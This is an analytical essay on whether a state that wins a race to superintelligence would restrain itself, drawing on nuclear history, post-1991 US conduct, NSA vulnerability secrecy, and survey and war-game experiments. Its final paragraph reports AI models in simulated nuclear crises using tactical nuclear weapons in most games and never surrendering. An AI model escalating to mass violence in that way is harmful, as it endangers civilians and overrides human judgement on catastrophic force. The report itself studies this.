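There is good evidence that moral objections helped keep the United States from launching a preventive war. These objections appear in secret papers as well as speeches, and Gentile, who takes the war plans much more seriously than Quester does, agrees that the ideal of never striking first kept preventive war from becoming official policy. But the objection to starting a war did not extend to killing civilians once one had begun. The same planners were willing to destroy seventy cities if the Soviet Union struck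 first. The Bikini board had also shown how to get around the objection by redefining aggression so that an American attack would count as defence.

This aversion would probably persist once a state had superintelligence, since it depends on how people see themselves rather than on how many weapons they have. But people might find less to object to, because an attack on a rival's computers might kill nobody and never become public, and the government could describe it as a safety measure. Some officials who would have refused to bomb Moscow would approve of such an attack, even if the rival lost its independence.

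No nuclear taboo yet existed to hold Truman back. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) defines the taboo as a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not just the fact that nobody uses them. In 1945 most Americans approved of the attacks on Japan, and the air force saw the bomb as a more powerful version of what it already had. The taboo began to develop in the 1950s, when a worldwide protest movement, countries without nuclear weapons and the United Nations helped make the bomb seem different from other weapons. The Soviet Union joined in because a ban would have hurt the Americans more. The American government resisted for years because it wanted to remain free to use the bomb.

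In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), Tannenwald argued that deterrence alone does not explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The monopoly years are a good example, since the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with. But its army could still threaten Europe, so the United States did face a conventional deterrent.

A similar taboo might eventually restrain states that have superintelligence, but it would be harder to create. Everyone can tell whether a nuclear bomb has gone off, whereas an AI might act against a rival in many ways, from spying to sabotage, with no equally clear line between what is acceptable and what isn't. The nuclear taboo also grew out of photographs of ruined cities and many years of argument, in which weak countries had some influence over strong ones. And because it forbids the use of a weapon, not the goal of conquest, a state could obey it and still conquer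 its neighbours with ordinary troops.

### Bostrom's reasons, and how they would change

Bostrom asks in *Superintelligence* why the United States did not use its monopoly to create a singleton, his term for a single agency able to solve all the major problems of global coordination. It could have tried to do this by threatening or attacking any country that started a nuclear programme. Or it could have used its arsenal as a bargaining chip to create a world government that alone held nuclear weapons, and the Baruch Plan was a version of this.

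He gives several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. They usually get less from each extra gain, so a state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. They may follow moral rules or act out a role instead of maximizing their power. They are unsure what such a drastic step would lead to, because revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power, 35 of the 60 might then turn on the other 25, so everyone has some reason to uphold the existing rules. Finally, conquering the world with nuclear weapons would have been appallingly destructive.

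Bostrom mainly asks whether these reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI acting for itself, and he thinks most of them might not. A government that controlled an obedient superintelligence would be an intermediate case. Its leaders would still be human, so they might still be satisfied with what they had or think conquest was wrong. But they would be less uncertain about the consequences, because they could ask the AI to predict them, and they would need fewer human accomplices who might betray them. The biggest change could be that a first strike would cause much less destruction. Bostrom imagines a state so advanced that it could disarm every other country "at the press of a button" without hurting anyone, and says that a first strike would then be far more tempting. He concludes that a future power with a large enough advantage from superintelligence is more likely to use that advantage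 than the United States was.

Truman had so many other reasons not to attack the Soviet Union in 1949 that we cannot tell from his decision how strong his moral aversion to attacking was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president valued dominance over the Soviet Union at 10, thought an attack had a 30 percent chance of achieving it, and put the harm the war would do to America and its allies at 50. Attacking would be worth 3 − 50, or −47, so even a president with no conscience would refuse. Now suppose that superintelligence raised the chance of success to 95 percent and cut the harm to 1. Attacking would then be worth 8.5, and only a moral aversion greater than that would prevent it. Truman may well have had an aversion that strong.

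Bostrom does not think a singleton would have to be bad. If a state used its lead to set up a fair and representative world government, he is not sure there would be any convincing moral objection. Other countries might still object to losing their independence without being asked.

### The bombs that fell and the threats that followed

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the obvious evidence against restraint. The United States used the atomic bomb within weeks of becoming the only country to have it, and killed more than 100,000 people, most of them civilians. However, Japan had started that war, and it regained its independence in 1952. The bombings are better evidence of what a democracy will do to an enemy during a war than of whether it will attack a rival in peacetime.

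A president can have little control over how a new weapon is used. In *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Ross (2026) reviews a history which argues that Truman hardly made a decision at all. He inherited a project that could proceed without him and let his subordinates manage it. He seems to have believed that Hiroshima was a military base, and the second bomb probably surprised him. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered that no more be dropped without his approval and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He then spent years keeping the weapons out of military hands, which Wellerstein thinks helped prevent their use. This reflects well on Truman's character, but he learned restraint only after two cities had been destroyed. A leader who misunderstood a superintelligence as badly might not have a chance to correct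 the mistake.

Later presidents used the bomb to make threats. In November 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, Truman told reporters that its use was under "active consideration". In private, officials debated using it against China without the UN's approval. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2015) quotes a State Department planner, John Emmerson, who warned that this would seriously damage America's moral position and that many countries would denounce it. Eisenhower's administration hinted at nuclear attacks on China in 1953 and again in 1955, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan. China had no nuclear weapons, though it was allied with the Soviet Union. The United States made these threats over the war in Korea and the islands, and did not demand that China's government give up power. But China decided to build its own bomb in January 1955, so its leaders were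 evidently unwilling to rely on American restraint.

### How much weight the case can bear

An advocate of racing can fairly say that the United States had a large advantage over a government it feared and hated, heard serious arguments for using it, and did not attack. This is awkward for offensive realists, who expect great powers to take a chance at dominance when they get one. They can reply that the United States never had such a chance, and the war plans support that reply.

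The American atomic monopoly should change people's minds only slightly, because even a merely prudent government would probably not have attacked the Soviet Union. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that the American government of the 1940s was truly restrained or merely prudent. A restrained government would almost certainly not have attacked, with a probability of, say, 95 percent. For a prudent government, whose generals said an attack would not work, that probability might be 70 percent. After learning that there was no attack, this person should be about 58 percent confident that the government was restrained. If an attack had been easy and sure to succeed, and a merely prudent government would have held back only 10 percent of the time, the same outcome would justify about 90 percent confidence.

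It is also mostly evidence about one president, Truman. His successor, Eisenhower, was less certain. In September 1953, when the American arsenal was much larger and the Soviet Union was catching up, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". According to Gilbert's *Preempt or Prevent*, a committee under the retired general James Doolittle also considered preventive war that year, and proposed giving the Soviet Union a deadline to come to terms. Eisenhower's administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954. By then the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, and the United States had even less reason to think it could win such a war with bearable losses.

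## How states have used other large advantages

The American atomic monopoly lasted only four years, and American generals doubted that the bomb could win a war. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had a broader lead that lasted much longer. That period is probably the best record of how a democracy treats other countries when none can match it.

### The United States after 1991

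Political scientists call the world unipolar when one state is far stronger than any other. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro measured the American lead two decades into the period of American unipolarity. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending, and its ocean-going navy was stronger than all the others combined. It spent 80% as much on military research alone as China spent on its entire armed forces. Monteiro also cited a 2006 study by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who calculated that a surprise American attack would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons.

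William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that such a large lead keeps the peace, and developed the argument with Stephen Brooks in *World Out of Balance* (2008). In their view, no country can hope to beat the leader, so none starts a contest with it, and the leader has the means and the motive to calm quarrels among the others. Ikenberry expects a wise leader to bind itself through institutions, and his followers can add that America's allies stayed after the Soviet threat had gone. NATO had 16 members in 1991 and now has 32, and the new members asked to join. In 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against a treaty that would have kept an American naval base at Subic Bay. The US Navy left the following year, though it could easily have stayed.

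The United States also helped China, its most likely future rival, to grow. A Pentagon draft that leaked in 1992 proposed preventing any new rival from emerging, but the government dropped the proposal and later supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Self-interest may explain this too. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the United States has to accommodate China's economic growth if it wants to keep its military lead.

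Waltz interpreted NATO's expansion very differently from Ikenberry's followers. In his 2000 essay on realism after the Cold War, he argued that the United States was behaving as unchecked powers typically do, expanding its alliance over Russian objections because Russia was too weak to stop it. Both interpretations are reasonable, since Poland wanted to join and Russia had no say in the decision.

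Monteiro's main evidence is how often the United States has been at war. By 2011 it had fought Iraq over Kuwait, Serbia over Kosovo, the Taliban in Afghanistan, and Iraq again. It had been at war in 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, or 59%. The figures he cites for earlier American history imply 33 years of war in the previous 213, or about 15%.

The count depends heavily on how long the wars lasted. Without the war in Afghanistan it falls to 10 years out of 22, and without the second Iraq war as well it falls to 2. But in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) found a significant increase after 1990 in how often the United States intervened. Their statistical models allow for the influence of earlier interventions on later ones. They also suggest that unipolarity may draw the leading state into more disputes without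 making the world as a whole more violent.

Monteiro's explanation doesn't require the leader to be aggressive. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could ask the other for protection. In a unipolar world, a small state that quarrels with the leader has no other superpower to ask, so it must either give in or arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons. If it starts to arm, the leader may attack before the weapons are ready. The leader could avoid these wars by withdrawing from the region, but then local states might fight each other.

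Monteiro and Wohlforth disagree less than it seems, because they mostly count different wars. Monteiro accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when only one exists. He divides the remaining states into major powers, which could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war, and minor powers, which could not. He classes every country with nuclear weapons as a major power, and all four American wars were against minor powers.

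A decisive strategic advantage would turn every other country into a minor power. Monteiro warns that his theory no longer applies once one state can control how all the others behave abroad. Wars might be rarer in that world because no state would dare to resist, but the dominant state would not be showing restraint, since the others would have lost much of their self-rule.

### Who could have stopped the invasion of Iraq?

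The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a good test of the checks relied on by advocates of an American victory in the race to superintelligence. Congress debated the war in public and authorised it in October 2002, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. But its members depended on the executive branch for information about Iraq's weapons. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the key judgements in the main intelligence report were overstated or unsupported by the evidence. Congress would depend even more on the executive branch for information about a secret superintelligence project.

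Allies objected more strongly than Congress did. France and Germany opposed the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory. The United States could not get the UN Security Council to approve an attack, and UN inspectors in Iraq wanted more time. President Bush invaded anyway in March 2003, and his forces took Baghdad in three weeks. They found no stockpiles of the weapons he had warned about. American officials then governed Iraq for more than a year.

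The United States did not show restraint when it invaded Iraq in 2003, because it overthrew the government and took away the country's self-rule. But it later restored self-rule and annexed nothing, and in 2008 Bush agreed to remove all American troops by the end of 2011, which Obama did. Few conquerors have behaved as well. However, the Iraqi insurgency, which helped to kill about 4,500 American troops, probably did more than Congress to persuade the United States to leave. When voters gave the opposition control of Congress in 2006, Bush responded by sending more troops. A superintelligence that could easily suppress an insurgency would remove much of the pressure to withdraw.

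Bush argued for the Iraq war by saying that the United States could not wait for a hostile dictatorship to acquire terrible weapons. An American president could easily say the same about a Chinese superintelligence programme. Defenders of the war can say that a peaceful country would have had nothing to fear, since Saddam Hussein had invaded two of his neighbours, but Chinese officials would probably pay more attention to Bush's argument.

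### Germ weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. The country had worked on these weapons since the Second World War and had one of the most advanced programmes in the world. Giving them up looks like a sacrifice that could prove good intentions.

Nixon had less to lose by giving up germ weapons than it seems. *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, describes several motives. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, so generals had little use for them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire. Germ weapons were also cheap enough for poor countries to build, so the United States would be safer if nobody had them. Nixon also wanted good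 publicity after the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the death of thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah, had embarrassed the government.

Superintelligence would be almost the opposite case, because it would be extremely useful and no other weapon could replace it. A state might have reasons like Nixon's to give up a particular use of AI, such as designing diseases that could spread back to its own people, but that would be little evidence that it would give up dominance.

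The CIA did not fully obey Nixon's order. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, even though Nixon had extended the ban to toxins. The amount was tiny compared with what the army destroyed, but it was enough to kill thousands of people.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's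 existence in 1992.

Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. He may have been making excuses, but if he was telling the truth, the United States gave up a class of weapons without reassuring the people it most needed to reassure. The Soviet Union also gained an advantage from its rival's restraint, and advocates of racing fear China would do the same if the United States stopped.

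### Keeping software flaws secret

Governments also have to decide what to do with advantages that nobody else knows about. If the National Security Agency, the main American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it for everyone. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers, leaving Americans who use the same software exposed.

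Under rules the White House published in 2017, a board of officials from ten departments and agencies decides whether to disclose a software flaw the US government knows about or keep it secret. They consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying. If they cannot agree, they vote. After a year, they review any decision to keep a flaw secret. Some flaws are exempt, including certain ones the government learns about from foreign partners. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how many it had used first.

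The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. The NSA used the tool for more than five years, according to the *Washington Post*, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack that did about $10 billion of damage.

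The NSA apparently used EternalBlue to gather intelligence rather than to wreck other countries' economies, which is a kind of restraint. But it left even close allies vulnerable for years without telling them. The government counts harm to foreigners mainly when that harm might in turn hurt the United States, and it did not expect to lose control of EternalBlue.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

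The United States now has a similar choice over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased AI models, each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

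The government knew long before the public did. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traces the private conversations back to the summer and reports that the administration asked the companies to pause their AI cryptography research, partly for fear that China might steal it. He could not establish whether they all complied. Sources quoted in The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused. But the companies' statement defends continued testing, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took it to mean that they had not stopped.

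On December 2 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum standards faster. The same day, it joined two other agencies in saying that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's cyber security agency had learned of the encryption discovery from the Americans through classified channels. It confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

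Encouraging people to switch is some evidence of restraint, because the NSA could read more foreign messages if everyone kept using weak codes. But a selfish government would also encourage it, since American banks and agencies use the same codes and a foreign laboratory might find the same weaknesses. The companies' statement does not address whether the NSA may exploit those weaknesses before people switch. The NSA could have years to do so, as even the American government has until 2030 to finish the change, and poorer countries will probably take longer.

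The NSA is considering a requirement that it see any significant AI code-breaking results first. Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the government is right to make such decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that Ethereum's security now depends on trusting AI companies not to hide attacks, The Block reports. Foreign governments similarly have to trust these companies, and they have to trust the NSA as well.

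There is good reason for secrecy here, because publishing an attack on working systems would help criminals before anyone could switch. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail in July, but neither affected any system in use. But a government that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would keep the same details secret.

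### Omdurman and Fashoda

Britain, a parliamentary state, fought colonial wars against enemies it could defeat with very few losses. In 1896 it began to conquer Sudan, partly to keep France away from the upper Nile. On September 2, 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under General Herbert Kitchener met an army of about 50,000 outside Omdurman. Kitchener had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats. His troops killed roughly 10,000 of the enemy and lost 48 men.

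Kitchener's British and Egyptian troops killed many of the Sudanese wounded at the Battle of Omdurman in 1898. Winston Churchill, who fought in the battle as a young officer, wrote to his mother that this disgraced the victory. Newspapers and some members of Parliament protested, especially when they learned that Kitchener had destroyed the tomb of the Mahdi, the founder of the Sudanese state, and thrown his bones into the Nile. Parliament nevertheless thanked Kitchener and voted him £30,000. Britain ruled Sudan, formally together with Egypt, until 1956.

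Less than three weeks after the Battle of Omdurman, Kitchener reached Fashoda, farther up the Nile, where a French officer named Marchand had occupied an old fort with about 150 men. Kitchener could easily have destroyed them. Instead, he drank whisky with Marchand and raised the Egyptian flag rather than the British one to avoid giving offence. The two governments argued for weeks while Britain prepared its fleet for war, and then France withdrew. Marchand's force was far weaker than the Sudanese army Kitchener had just defeated, but attacking it would have risked war with a great power.

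Britain in 1898 was less democratic than any country in Amodei's coalition, since women and many poorer men could not vote in national elections. Racism also made it easier to kill Africans. Modern voters might object more to a massacre.

### Strong rivals and weak enemies

States that have shown restraint toward strong rivals have still attacked weak enemies. The United States invaded Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, but has not attacked North Korea since that country tested one in 2006. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korea's foreign ministry then called Libya's disarmament a trick to prepare the country for invasion. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, before Iran had a bomb, and went to war with it the following year.

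Other countries have behaved similarly. Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine but has avoided attacking NATO. It invaded Ukraine despite having promised in 1994 to respect the country's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and has taken disputed reefs from Vietnam and the Philippines while avoiding a fight with the United States. Neither country's record suggests that its leaders would show restraint toward a United States that could not defend itself.

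Weakness alone did not lead the United States to attack a country. By a rough count, eight countries without nuclear weapons were on openly hostile terms with the United States for much of the period from 1991 to 2011: Afghanistan, Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Serbia, Sudan and Syria. The United States overthrew or helped to overthrow three of these eight governments. It rarely tried to do so in the 170 or so other countries without nuclear weapons. Eight cases are too few for a forecast, and another historian might choose a different eight. But a China that had lost the race to superintelligence would have more in common with these hostile countries than with a friendly one such as the Philippines.

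The closest thing to a counterexample is the United States' treatment of Russia in the mid-2000s. If Lieber and Press were right, the United States might have been able to disarm Russia, but it did not try. Their calculation depended on complete surprise, and a single surviving submarine could have destroyed several American cities. The two countries were also on fairly good terms at the time, so American leaders had little reason to attack.

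## What experiments show about power and the use of force

Experimenters can change one fact at a time, whereas historians cannot rerun 1946 with a larger American arsenal or 2003 with a better-armed Iraq. For example, experimenters can tell half of a group that Americans would die in a war, omit this for the other half, and compare the answers. Most of the relevant surveys concern nuclear weapons, so they show how people judge an attack that is terrible for its victims, which an attack using superintelligence might not be.

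### Would voters object to an attack?

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans have a taboo against nuclear weapons strong enough that they would reject them even when nothing else worked as well. It asked Americans about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. When a nuclear strike and a conventional one each had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about 51% did. People who still objected seemed to fear mainly that other countries would follow the example and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. A government with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore that fear, because nobody would be able to follow its example. But an attack on terrorists who are about to get a bomb is easy to justify, so these answers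 are weak evidence about whether Americans would support an unprovoked attack on China.

Sagan and Valentino then designed a harder choice, modelled on Truman's in 1945. In their story, Iran attacks the United States after American sanctions, and the United States is slowly winning a ground war. Finishing the ground war would kill 20,000 American soldiers. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war but kill 100,000 civilians. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56% of a representative sample preferred the nuclear strike. In a separate group, 67% preferred a conventional bombing that would kill just as many people. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* gives the sample size as 620. That is small for a survey with several versions of the story, so differences of a few points mean little.

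Stanford News (2017) reported that when the strike would kill 2 million civilians, about 48% still preferred it and 60% would approve of it. The gap matters because presidents rarely ask voters before an attack, and some people who would not have chosen the strike would support the president afterwards.

Offering a peace deal only partly reduced support for the nuclear strike. Another group could also choose a deal that left Iran's supreme leader in place as a religious figure without political power. According to War on the Rocks, 41.1% accepted the deal and 40.3% still preferred the nuclear strike.

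In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) repeated the Iran story with 2,957 American adults and varied the number of soldiers at risk. When the story mentioned political tension at home but no American deaths, 13.8% chose to kill 100,000 civilians. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50% did. The number of Iranian deaths mattered much less. Raising it from 100,000 to 2 million made little difference unless at least 8,000 American soldiers were at risk. The participants were paid online volunteers, recruited to include equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country. The differences between versions are more reliable because the researchers assigned the versions at random.

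Support was lowest in the version without American deaths, which is the closest these surveys come to an unnecessary attack. This is mildly reassuring, because most people who accepted mass killing did so to protect their own soldiers, and a country that could easily disarm its rival would have no soldiers at risk. However, a president could give a similar reason for attacking by saying that a Chinese superintelligence might kill millions of Americans. The surveys suggest that voters would respond strongly to that claim and that harm to foreigners would do little to deter them.

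Slovic and colleagues also found that the available options affect what people will accept. Some participants first chose between continuing the war and launching a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose. Similarly, a cyberattack that crippled China's AI industry could seem humane compared with bombing its data centres, even if both would leave China at America's mercy.

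Support for a strike depended more on personality than on party. The researchers asked about eight attitudes related to punishment, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to support a strike as people who held one or none. Overall, 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats supported killing 100,000 civilians, but among the most punitive people, about 47% of both parties did. A foreign government trying to predict an American president might therefore learn more from the president's views on punishment than from the president's party.

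*Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) found that people in Britain, France and Israel, like Americans, were more willing to use nuclear weapons when these worked better. Schwartz (2024) tested American policymakers' long-held assumption that people judge foreign countries more harshly than their own. In the survey experiments, run in the United States and India and described by Schwartz in Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country. Support was no lower for an ally or partner than for the respondent's own government. A winning state might therefore face less outrage from its allies than it feared. But none of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to worry about retaliation.

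### Would anyone punish a broken promise?

A promise of restraint is more believable if leaders expect to suffer for breaking it. Most research on this concerns leaders who threaten to fight and then back down. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (2015), Levy and colleagues argued that if voters dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it, and their survey experiment supported this.

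When other researchers repeated the experiment in July and August 2021, they reproduced only half of the result. According to *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), Americans still punished a president who backed down from a threat. But they supported a president who entered a war after promising to stay out as much as one who had been consistent. This suggests that public disapproval may do little to hold leaders to promises of restraint, though two surveys are too few to settle the matter, and American troops were leaving Afghanistan during the second.

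Experiments may overstate even the penalties that researchers do find. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so an experiment built around an inconsistent leader will produce disapproval whatever the subject. A real president would also offer an excuse. If the White House said China had broken a deal first, for example, many voters would not think the president had been inconsistent.

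Breaking a promise can make foreigners trust a state less. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which 1,515 American adults read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Some also read that this broke an earlier commitment to peace, which cut the share who thought China would keep future promises by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the fall was only 5 points and could have been due to chance. But learning about the commitment barely changed respondents' willingness to work with either government. A build-up is also much milder than an attack. The loss of trust would matter little to a state that no longer needed others to trust it.

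A promise reassures a rival only if the rival also expects voters to punish the leader for breaking it. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* provides some encouraging evidence from an experiment with 1,404 Americans, in which people in a threatened country correctly expected the other side's leader to lose support by backing down. However, that experiment concerned threats, and if voters do not punish broken promises of restraint, a perceptive rival will not expect them to.

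Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested directly whether people trust powerful states less. They asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in a crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to islands that Japan controls. China promised peaceful relations in return. Some participants read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

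Greater Chinese power lowered belief in China's promise by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, while a record of restraint raised it by 0.34 points. The record seemed to help about as much when China was strong as when it was weak, which is encouraging for a country that hopes to build a good reputation before it gains superintelligence. But both effects were small, and being the stronger power in one region is very different from being able to disarm everyone. The record might seem much less relevant if China had kept its deal with Vietnam only because breaking it would have been dangerous.

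The participants were ordinary citizens, but some officials have reasoned the same way. Cebul and colleagues quote Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister, who complained to UN weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another American attack even if it complied. Iraq therefore had less reason to comply, even though it took American threats seriously.

### Does power change the people who hold it?

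Patell and Guest worry that officials' intentions might change once they have overwhelming power. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) studied this on a small scale in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. Participants played for real money in games where a leader decided how much everyone received. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole with less. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from.

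A second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over several rounds. Those who scored higher on a measure of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. If presidents are similar, a president's good record before taking office, or even a first year of restraint, should not reassure a rival very much.

DeCelles and colleagues (2012) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* They measured people's moral identity, which is how central qualities such as fairness and compassion are to their sense of self. In one experiment, 102 students wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each then took up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more improved a student's own chance of winning $100, but if the group took too much, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took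 about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults showed a similar pattern.

If DeCelles and colleagues are right that power brings out existing character, a country can reassure others by choosing the right leaders. That would not be enough if Bendahan and colleagues are right that power makes even well-chosen leaders worse, and the country would need limits on power that do not depend on character. Both could be partly right, because character might determine how leaders behave at first and power might then change them.

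Moral character might not help foreigners much. The students with a strong moral identity were generous to members of their own group. A president with the same sense of duty might feel it mainly toward Americans and believe that disarming China was the responsible way to protect them. The punitive respondents in the Iran survey also had strong moral convictions, which made them more willing to kill.

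This kind of research has a poor replication record. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original results, 97% were statistically significant, but only 36% of the replications were. One famous experiment with 42 people found that standing in a powerful pose changed hormone levels and made people take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated it with 200 people and found neither effect, and one of the original researchers later disowned the finding. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is the best-known study claiming that power makes people cruel, but it is also weak evidence because the experimenters encouraged the guards to be tough.

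Bendahan's first experiment deserves more weight than the student experiment by DeCelles and colleagues. It had more participants, and its leaders had real power over other people's money, whereas the students only remembered feeling powerful. Splitting 102 students by essay and moral identity leaves about 25 in each group, so a few unusual students could have produced the pattern. The testosterone finding in Bendahan's second experiment needs similar caution. Even the best of these games lasted only hours and involved small sums. None of the leaders had advisers, opponents or years to get used to being obeyed, and none had spent decades competing for the job.

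### What players do in war games

War games include some of what surveys leave out, such as colleagues who argue, opponents who respond and experts. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly reviewed declassified records of games that American officials played during the Cold War and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that officials may be more cautious than the public, but their opponents in the games could usually retaliate or had a powerful ally that could.

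*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) bears more directly on what leaders do when they think an attack is safe. It describes a war game with 580 players in which some teams had a secret way to hack into an enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system was vulnerable. Vulnerable teams did not rush to use their nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from teams whose overconfidence in their hacking ability encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

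This result suggests that the weaker state in a race to superintelligence might be less likely to start a preventive war out of fear than many strategists expect. More worryingly, the leading state might attack because it trusted its technology too much. The players did not have a decisive strategic advantage, and the hack might have failed. If uncertain advantages already tempt people to attack, a reliable one would probably tempt them more.

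Few games have dealt with an AI race itself. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Over four years, the organisers repeatedly saw races become unstable. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold, and the theft of AI systems could change who was ahead. The organisers thought cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

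That paper describes patterns the organisers noticed but does not measure how often leaders or runners-up attacked, so it cannot be used to estimate either rate. The organisers also chose the rules, including how dangerous AI would be and what players could do about it. If unchecked racing ends badly in a game, players will tend to learn to cooperate, whether or not real AI would have the same effect.

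AI models can play far more war games than people can, but they may not behave like officials. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly on particular decisions. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. No model surrendered, however badly it was losing.

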